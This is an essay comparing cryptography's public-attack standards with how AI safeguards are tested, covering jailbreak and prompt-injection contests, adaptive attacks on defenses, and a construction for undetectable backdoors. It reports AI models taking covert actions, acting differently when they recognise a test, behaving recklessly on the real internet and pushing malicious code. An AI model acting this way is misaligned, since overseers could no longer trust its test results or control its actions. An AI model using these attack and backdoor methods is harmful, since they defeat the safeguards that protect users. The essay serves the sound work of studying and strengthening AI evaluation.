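NIST's rounds give analysts a year or more to attack a fixed target, but AI models change faster than reviewers can work. Anthropic's report described its models as of July 15. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section 97 days later, after Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5. METR now prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals rather than each model at release. This is sensible, but it makes the claim being tested even broader.

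A more basic difference is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A signature scheme performs the same computation whether a NIST reviewer or a spy is attacking it. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, and a contrived scenario often contains signs that it is a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and four colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

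Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found later that year that it does. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this kind of reasoning and more when they reduced it. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

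In 2026, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the hacking incident, and both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had recognized the evaluation. AISI had run the exercise, and Anthropic had seen the models' behavior in detail and has access to their inner workings. If they can't agree on what a good result means, an outsider testing a published model would have little chance of working it out.

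A model can also behave worse because it mistakes reality for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic's transcript search covered, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task recklessly. The result of a test depends on what the model takes its situation to be, and testers can't fully control that. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

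### How exact are the cryptographic claims?

Cryptography's security claims rest on unproved assumptions. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, show that researchers can still state such an assumption precisely.

Their example is the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which concerns schemes that a quantum computer would break. It starts from a fixed public element g of a group and secret random numbers x, y and z. An algorithm A sees g^x and g^y together with either g^(xy) or the unrelated g^z, and it answers 1 or 0. The assumption is that, for every efficient A,

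|Pr[A(g^x, g^y, g^z) = 1] − Pr[A(g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the security parameter n, which sets the size of the group. In other words, no efficient algorithm can tell the related element from the random one noticeably better than by guessing.

This assumption is unproved, but it is completely stated, and anyone who finds a suitable A has refuted it. Judson and Feigenbaum call such an assumption "separable", because its truth doesn't depend on whether it is used in a bank, a messaging app or anything else. Claims about AI safety are also unproved, but they lack such a complete statement. Whether a model poses a low risk depends on who is using it, with what tools and under whose supervision, so a tester who changes any of these may be testing a different claim.

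The attacker's budget is a weaker point for cryptography. The argument over how to count memory access resumed in October 2023, when Bernstein accused NIST of multiplying two numbers that it should have added in its estimate of the work needed to break Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber. If one step of an attack requires 2^25 operations for computing and the equivalent of another 2^35 for fetching data, the total is about 2^35. Multiplying them gives 2^60, which would make the attack appear to need 33 million times as much work. NIST rejected Bernstein's analysis, and the two sides never settled the matter.

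The estimates also change as attacks improve. In his blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to, 2026), Bernstein recalled a 2010 paper that proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations. Many small improvements to the attacks have since brought the figure far below that, and he listed two more from the last months of 2025. So the budget row in the table holds a number that experts dispute and revise.

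Some cryptographic breaks are also hard to check, as the month of work on Claude's attack on seven-round AES showed. But the checkers are examining a mathematical argument about a fixed scheme, and they can usually test a doubtful attack on a smaller version of it. AI testers have no small-scale version of a catastrophe whose results would apply as reliably to the full-scale one.

### What falls outside the definition

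The forgery game lets the attacker see signatures but not how long the software takes to run. Kyber's reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, two for KyberSlash and one for Clangover. In the KyberSlash cases, the software divided numbers that depended on secret data, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers. Most Kyber libraries needed patches.

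Bernstein complained that cryptographers generally don't count such attacks as "cryptanalysis" of Kyber, because the fault is in the software, not the specification. The distinction is useful to researchers but doesn't matter to a user whose key has leaked.

AI safeguards have the same gap between design and operation. Anthropic deployed its first models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web reported that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A contest to defeat the classifiers would not have revealed this omission, however precise its rules.

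Bernstein also criticized a claim that a supporter of Kyber had made in an argument about internet standards. The supporter wrote that no known cryptanalysis exploited a certain structure, at a certain rank and at the chosen parameters, to do better than general attacks on lattices. Bernstein argued that each qualification excludes a class of attack that has already succeeded somewhere. He called such a statement "content-free" if its author has chosen the criteria to exclude every known attack. He also thought this one was false, because a paper from February 2026 claims to save a few bits by using exactly that structure.

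Anthropic's claims look similarly narrow. One of them concerns catastrophic harm "from reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging, emerging from internal usage", where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic does make separate claims about most of the excluded cases. But the cryptographic claim in Bernstein's example is better, because it was still exact enough for one paper to contradict after its author had narrowed it until hardly anything remained.

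After Bernstein's attack disproved one of FrodoKEM's official security claims, the designers renamed the attacked version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and replaced it with a revised one. They could change the claim afterwards, but everyone could see that they had.

### AI properties with exact definitions

We can fill in all four rows of the table for some properties of AI systems. The best known is certified robustness, which applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into "dog" and "cat". A classifier f is robust at an input x with radius r if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size at most r. A break is a single δ within the radius that changes the answer, and anyone can check it by running the classifier.

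In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to guarantee this for large image classifiers with a method called randomised smoothing.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise of strength σ to each one.
2. Let the classifier label every copy, and use the most common label as the answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label.
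4. If p is above one half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for instance, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

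The attacker may make any change within the radius and wins if the label changes. The attacker may also use unlimited computing power, since the guarantee doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. Because p is estimated by sampling, a certificate can be wrong, with a probability of 0.1% in the paper's experiments. In these respects the claim is stronger than anything NIST has standardised.

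It is also very narrow. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images. A photograph at the usual resolution consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, alters each by about a third of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The definition doesn't cover an attacker who turns the photograph sideways or puts a sticker on the object in it.

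Papernot explained why a wider guarantee is hard to get. Developers train and test models on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an attacker chooses inputs that don't. A mathematician can describe every small change an attacker might make to an image, but nobody has a comparable description of all the ways to ask for help with a weapon. Developers can still define a stand-in exactly, as contests do when they count extracting a particular secret phrase as a win, but then someone has to argue that the stand-in represents the harm.

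### Flaws that no test can find

Even an exact definition doesn't guarantee that testing can find every failure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide a flaw from any feasible amount of testing. The paper's simplest construction uses a digital signature scheme.

The developer trains an ordinary classifier and adds a check that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives a wrong answer the developer chose; otherwise it answers normally. The developer has the private key and can plant a valid signature in almost any input by making tiny changes to it. To detect the change, a tester without the key would have to find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, and any such input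 contains a forged signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no practical number of queries will find one.

A tester who could read the model's internals might notice the extra check. A second construction, for certain simple kinds of network, hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect every parameter and all the training data. It relies on an assumption related to the hardness of lattice problems. Outsiders can therefore be prevented from testing a model by the same kind of mathematics that lets them test a signature scheme.

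The theorem covers only classifiers that someone has sabotaged on purpose, and it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces flaws this well hidden. Nobody has proved that the second construction carries over to large language models. But if the developer, or someone with access to the developer's systems, might be dishonest, the theorem rules out any general argument that a model is safe because it passed its tests.

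One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". The company argues that inserting a capable backdoor unnoticed during its training process would be difficult, and that few people would have a motive to try. It doesn't rely on tests of the finished model for this claim. An outsider would have to test these arguments about security and staff by investigating the company, because attacking the model could not settle them.

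## How have AI defences fared when outsiders attacked them?

Designers of AI defenses often make claims that outsiders can test by attacking the defenses, and most of the claims tested so far have been wrong. In four studies published between 2017 and 2025, researchers re-tested 44 defenses and broke 42 at least in part. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, worked on all four studies. In the best-documented public contests, participants have also found ways past every language model, although few of those contests tested a claim that a developer had stated beforehand.

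### Adversarial examples and adaptive attacks

The record begins with image classifiers. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. When the photograph is altered too slightly for people to notice, the classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

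Fooling image classifiers attracted researchers because the problem was simple and had an exact winning condition, much like the one for certified robustness. They studied it even though nobody expects criminals to try to get a cat labelled as guacamole. The attacker has to make the classifier mislabel an image without changing it by more than a fixed amount, for example 8 brightness steps per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

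Attacks on image classifiers are also easy to automate. Developers train a network by calculating how to adjust its parameters so that it makes fewer errors. An attacker can use the same calculation to adjust an image's pixels so that the network makes more errors. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defense against such attacks worked.

In a static test, a designer runs a fixed set of attacks that earlier researchers made for other systems. This shows only that those old attacks fail. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows how the defense works designs an attack specifically for it. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes this kind of attacker.

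### Four re-evaluations

| Published | Defenses tested | Broken | What the designers had claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 methods of detecting altered images | 10 | Altered images differ detectably from natural ones |
| 2018 | 9 image defenses from one conference | 6 fully, 1 partly | The defense resists attackers with full access to the model |
| 2020 | 13 image defenses from three conferences | 13 | The same, in most cases after the designers' own adaptive attacks |
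| 2025 | 12 defenses for language models | 12, fully or substantially | Attacks almost never succeed, in most cases |

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods from seven recent papers. The methods were designed to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know a detector was present, and all ten failed against an attacker who did.

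In the next study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018. They found that seven had the same weakness. These defenses disrupted the calculation that attackers use to choose their changes to an input, which made standard attack programs fail, but the adversarial examples still existed. The team worked around the disruption and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They published the results before the conference took place.

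The two defences that held up both relied on adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. The stronger one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. That is a poor score for a security measure, but the defence performed as well under the new attacks as its designers had claimed.

Designers then began to test their defenses more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked 13 recent defenses and circumvented every one without new tools, using attacks that were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

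Tramèr's team contacted the designers of all 13 defenses before submitting its paper. One group did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. There was little to dispute because success was exactly defined, as it is for forging a signature.

### Designers who ruled out a flaw they had

By 2020 specialists knew about the weakness that Athalye's team had described. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he was most worried because new papers discussed this weakness and argued at length that their good results did not come merely from disrupting the attacker's calculation. He wrote that in all cases they did.

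These arguments resemble the known-attack statements in NIST submissions, but they failed in a worse way. WalnutDSA's designers were largely right that older attacks on braid schemes did not work on theirs, and it took new attacks to break it. The designers of the image defenses were wrong about a flaw that others had already documented, so readers could not rely on their discussion of known attacks even for the attacks it covered.

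Carlini offered three explanations. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained to build models rather than break them. Expert reviewers are scarce, and each main conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some weak papers were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot the problem. Designers also have little reason to attack their own defenses thoroughly, because they usually can't publish one they have broken.

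NIST submitters have the same conflict of interest, but their rivals have a reason to look for flaws. A conference can accept any number of AI defences, and researchers don't have to attack each other's defences to get a paper accepted. A few people therefore did much of the outside testing and kept doing it, as Ward Beullens did with multivariate signatures.

The problem continued after 2020. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found a bug in the evaluation code for a defense published at a leading security conference. Changing one line of that code reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. When Carlini told the designers, they proposed adding a component to block the attack.

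AI agents may eventually make up for the shortage of attackers, as they have begun to do in cryptanalysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without human help.

### Carlini's comparison with ciphers

Carlini compared this record with that of symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key, in his slides for another talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

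The comparison is a little unfair to machine learning. The designers of AES could draw on decades of earlier work on ciphers and choose every operation in their own. The designer of an image defense has to protect a network that learned its behavior from data, and nobody fully understands what it learned. Still, the gap in results is real. Carlini said in a talk that researchers had written almost 10,000 papers on adversarial examples, and that the best defenses' scores on a standard test had improved for a while and then levelled off.

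Carlini (2019), in the slides *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, used a scale he credited to the computer scientist David Evans to illustrate the difference in standards.

| Field | Attack success rate that counts as secure | Rate that counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Computer systems | 2^−32 | 2^−20 |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 (one in two) | 2^0 (always) |

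The table is partly a joke, but it shows a serious difference in standards. Cryptographers treat a twofold improvement in an attack as a break, even if the attack remains hopeless in practice, whereas a machine learning defense was doing well if it stopped half of all attacks.

In the same slides, Carlini concluded that machine learning was further behind than cryptography had been in the 1990s. He compared it to cryptography before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s gave the subject its mathematical foundations. Until then, cryptographers had no general definition of a secure cipher. The analogy fits language models better than image classifiers, because the image problem had an exact definition and researchers still could not solve it.

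### Language-model defenses

Defenses for language models mostly address two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance to provide dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem of defending language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate than that of defending image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything at all. Text also changes in whole words rather than tiny steps, so the calculation that made attacks on image classifiers reliable works badly on language models. Carlini could check an image defense in two days, but he doubted that anyone in the world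 could do the same for a language-model defense.

In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defenses that covered a wide range of techniques (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some defenses gave the model extra instructions or trained it on examples of attacks. Others added a separate filter or a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

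The team tested each defense separately, using the benchmark from the defense's original paper where possible. They chose the attack method most likely to succeed against each one, usually an automated search that revised its attempts based on the defended system's responses. They then checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that the scoring program had wrongly counted as successes.

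Attackers' reported success rates against most of the defenses had been near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, while the team's attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still failed 71% of the time.

The automated search succeeded against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time once it had the full details. Keeping the design secret stopped some attacks, but far too few to be a reliable protection.

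The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people faced 40 challenges based on different combinations of defenses, models and tasks, and beat them all. On a subset of cases that both humans and the automated search tried, the humans collectively succeeded in every case and the search in 69%. Testing only with automated attacks may therefore make a defense seem stronger than it is.

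Other studies have found similar weaknesses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed eight defenses against prompt injection more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested seven of the twelve defenses that Nasr's team had tested. On a small open model, attackers' average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Nasr's team had reached at least 71% against each of the seven. The two studies used different models and tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the same defenses can evidently look much better against a weaker attacker.

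A defence that used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it did better in April 2026. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets. An AI agent generated the attacks and refined them over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only exception was the set-up that checked answers with code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

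If those attacks were independent, zero leaks in 15,000 would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to that attacker. The check's task was also easy by the standards of AI safety, because a program can look for a known secret but not for "harm" in general.

### Public contests

Google researchers organised an early large contest for the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Teams submitted either defended image classifiers or programs that altered images, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. An attack scored when a classifier mislabelled an image that had changed by no more than a fixed amount per pixel. The winner among the 107 defence teams submitted a classifier that labelled about 95% of the altered images correctly.

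The attack programs had no access to the defenses they would face, so the contest did not test the defenses against attackers who knew their designs. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the second-placed defense with full knowledge of how it worked, its accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and Carlini did the same to the winning defense in April 2018. The contest's ranking was therefore a poor guide to how secure the defenses were.

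A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference came closer to NIST's method. Teams first submitted defenses for a language model, consisting of instructions and filters. The defenses had to keep a six-character string secret without making the model useless for ordinary work. Other teams then chatted with the defended models and tried to extract the strings. Success was beyond dispute because an attacker's answer could be checked against the secret string.

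All 44 defenses in the attack phase failed at least once. Teams could filter the model's answers with ordinary program code, but human attackers got around the filters. The same approach later survived the 15,000 automated attacks. The organisers published the defenses and about 137,000 conversations, so other researchers can study how each defense failed.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new set of classifiers designed to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. In an earlier private test, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all the questions. The public test ran for a week and drew 339 participants. Four got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

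The two results don't contradict each other, because the private test used an earlier version that refused far more harmless requests. But they show that people could learn little from the first result about the system Anthropic was considering for use. NIST's reviewers have the same difficulty when a team revises its scheme between rounds.

The security company Gray Swan now runs most of the largest contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behavior that participants targeted. An automated judge decided most cases, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American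 AI safety institutes.

A later contest defined a successful attack more exactly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models with instructions planted in material the models would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the model had taken a specified harmful action, and a second AI model scored whether the final answer hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

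Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, and the prizes have grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the October edition offered $300,000 and that Gray Swan called it the company's largest yet. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, one of the contest's sponsors, called it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

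A later Gray Swan contest, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, drew far more attempts than the 2025 contest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages. Of the participants, 1,179 broke a model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Models have become harder to break. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that skilled participants in the first contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. But an attack success rate of 0.3% is about 2^−8 on Carlini's scale, which is far too high to count as secure in any other field.

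### How the contests differ from NIST's process

| | Claim fixed beforehand | Design published | Exact winning condition | Time allowed | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, for each parameter set | Yes, in full | Yes | A year or more per round | Submissions, official comments and status reports |
| NeurIPS 2017 | Limits on the attacker, but no promised accuracy | Only afterwards, by leading teams | Yes | About three months | Rankings and leading teams' code |
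| SaTML 2024 | Yes: the secret will not leak | Only afterwards | Yes | Weeks | Defenses and conversations |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | In part: no universal jailbreak | General method only | No, a grader judged the answers | One week | Summary of results |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | No | No, and model names hidden | In part, with appeals to experts | 30 days | Totals and examples, with most attacks private |

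The difference in the first column matters more than most of the others. Breaking a NIST candidate shows that a specific claim was false, but the developers in Gray Swan's contests made no claim about how well their models would resist attack. An attack success rate of 0.5% therefore doesn't disprove anything, and a developer can present it as a good result because other models did worse.

Breaking an AI defence also has fewer consequences than breaking a NIST candidate. NIST can drop a broken candidate or require a new version, but none of these contests could stop a developer from releasing a model.

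The SaTML contest had nearly everything that makes NIST's process work, including a precise promise that its organisers required every team to make. It did this by using a secret string as a stand-in for harm, but it could not show how well the string represents harm.

NIST has also tried the looser kind of contest. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an autumn 2024 pilot run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and open to all US residents. Participants tried to get as many rule-breaking answers as they could from three language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later helped analyse the data from Dziemian's contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target" and describes contests as valuable because human attackers keep adapting.

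### Why the break rates are not comparable

The share of AI defenses broken (42 of 44) is not directly comparable with the share of NIST candidates broken (33 of 69), because Bernstein counted every candidate that NIST had accepted, whereas researchers who re-evaluate AI defenses choose which ones to test. They may choose defenses that look breakable, and a study that failed to break anything would be harder to publish.

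The 2018 study gave its researchers the least choice over which defenses to attack, because it covered almost all the relevant ones at one conference. Athalye's team left out three, two with mathematical proofs of security and one claimed to resist only attackers without access to the model. If all three had withstood attack, the share broken would be 7 of 12, or 58%. That is not far above the 48% for NIST's candidates, and with so few defenses the difference could easily be due to chance.

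Tramèr and colleagues looked for defenses that illustrated different ideas, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved difficult. Still, their 13 defenses were a small part of the published work. If AI defenses failed at NIST's rate of 48%, all 13 in a random sample would fail only about once in 14,000 samples. Either the team's choices favored weak defenses or AI defenses fail more than 48% of the time, and probably both are true.

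Selection may also have favoured the AI defences. Those in the 2018 and 2020 studies had passed expert review at leading conferences, while NIST accepted any submission with complete paperwork.

The word "break" also covers different things. Some of the NIST breaks rest on estimates of the computation an attack would need, whereas the AI researchers ran their attacks. But Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how much each break required. They also warned that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because the original papers had used different tests.

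Success rates in these contests depend heavily on what the organisers count. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7%, measured per user session. The choice of task matters even more, as attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model.

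Research covered in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also suggests that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. Dziemian's team removed exact duplicates, but a reworded copy would still count as new. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately.

A persistent attacker may well succeed even when each attempt has a low chance of working. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of breaks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model, with no sign by the end of the contest that attackers were running out of ways to break them.

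## Can AI systems be opened to attackers as cryptographic schemes are?

AI systems can be only partly opened to attackers. NIST publishes each candidate scheme in full years before anyone relies on it, and anyone may attack it and announce the result. The developers of the leading AI models don't fully meet any of these conditions, sometimes for good reasons. Cryptographers also become more secretive when an attack threatens systems in use, as they did in late 2026. NIST has not always made its own decisions as public as its candidates.

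### Publishing the whole system

A NIST candidate consists of a specification and code, both published online. A language model in use has more parts: the trained parameters, or weights, the developer's hidden instructions, the filters that screen questions and answers, and the monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and describe their filters only in general terms. Most outsiders can only send inputs and read the replies.

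The case for opening models is that outsiders find more flaws when they have more access. An attacker with the weights can calculate how a change to the input affects the output instead of guessing. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models this way to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5, though rarely on Claude 2. Keeping weights private had not protected the vulnerable closed models, and researchers learned of the weakness because other developers had released their weights. Keeping a safeguard's design secret doesn't help much either, as Nasr's team found with MELON.

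The case against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them once other people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Filters that run on the developer's servers aren't included with the weights. A company that published its whole system for testing would therefore also give everyone a version without safeguards.

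Cryptographers don't face this problem, because a signature scheme contains nothing dangerous. When HAWK failed, its designers lost a candidate, but no one's secrets were exposed. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon still has that ability when a filter hides it, and the claim under test is often that the filter hides it well enough. Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that a user can replace a leaked key. A developer whose model leaks can train a new one, but the leaked copies will still work.

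This argument is strong for the most capable models and weak for those that add little to what a search engine provides. It also doesn't apply to safeguards designed to survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. They reported that the model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), and they released the weights. This is close to a NIST submission because the claim includes a specific attacker's budget and anyone can try to disprove it. The paper also reports that the model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

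Publishing a jailbreak is risky because anyone who reads about it may be able to use it, whereas a new attack on a NIST candidate is useless to criminals. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can adjust a filter soon afterwards. An open model is easier to test but much harder to repair, because nobody can adjust a filter on every copy.

### Review before use

Public review of the post-quantum candidates lasted 55 months before NIST made its first selections, according to *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), a survey of how such contests reduce security risks. The same stage took 28 months for AES and 48 for SHA-3.

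Bernstein doubts that even this is long enough. After NIST cut the AES candidates to five, the public had nine months to send final comments. European experts called the effort spent analysing the finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into an earlier cipher, DES. The organisers of another competition, eSTREAM, selected a cipher called F-FCSR and removed it five months later because someone had broken it.

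Attackers can exploit a flawed design that people already depend on, as happened with the hash function MD5. Its designer published it in 1992, and nobody publicly produced a collision for 12 years. By 2010 at the latest, malware called Flame was exploiting MD5 collisions, using a variant of the attack that researchers had never seen. As Bernstein points out, a scheme that takes years to break was insecure all along, and well-funded attackers may break it before the public does.

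AI developers allow far less time. Anthropic had already released a newer model when METR published its October review. Most outsiders first get access to a model on the day of its release, so they test a system that customers are already using.

Some testing happens before release, but in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government can stop a release, which the public contests cannot do. But it publishes no criteria, list of models or reasons, so nobody outside can tell whether it stops the right ones.

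Long review matters less for a product that its maker can change quickly. Public-key cryptography is built into browsers, bank systems and devices, and replacing it takes years. Even though they are hurrying, Anthropic and OpenAI expect moving their own systems to post-quantum schemes to take until the first half of 2027. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it almost at once. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a model sooner if its likely faults will show up quickly and do little lasting damage. But quick withdrawal doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden or causes a catastrophe the first time it appears.

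Cryptographers don't always wait for a review to end before using a scheme either. Google and Cloudflare used SIKE in a large experiment on internet traffic before Castryck and Decru broke it. The companies combined it with a conventional scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### Who attacks, and on what terms

Rivalry gives cryptographers a reason to attack each other's candidates, but Bernstein also describes a less healthy incentive: universities pay academic cryptographers mainly to publish. When a scheme fails, its designers gain a citation and their colleagues gain a reason to write about the next one, while users suffer the damage. He argues that requiring every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need would prevent most breaks but also make papers harder to publish.

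There are also too few experts. A competition draws cryptanalysts' attention to its candidates, but it also leads people to design schemes that would not otherwise exist. Bernstein therefore thinks it is far from clear that each scheme gets more analysis than it would without a competition.

People who attack AI systems mostly work for prizes. The prize money in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest came to about $86 per participant. AI companies pay more for a single finding but attach conditions. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats with one universal jailbreak. Participants had to sign an agreement not to disclose their prompts, the model's answers or their findings, so the public can't check the result.

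The prizes are small compared with the cost of a serious search. Anthropic used about $100,000 of model time on the HAWK attack, four times OpenAI's prize. A jailbreak probably costs less to find than a new attack on a lattice scheme, but an outsider who searched as thoroughly would risk a lot of money for an uncertain prize.

People who attack a NIST candidate also have permission to do so, because NIST requires submitters to let anyone copy, alter and distribute their code for the review. By contrast, AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, and a company can close the account of a researcher who tries. Researchers may also fear lawsuits or prosecution under computer intrusion laws.

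Several recent proposals would give AI researchers more protection.

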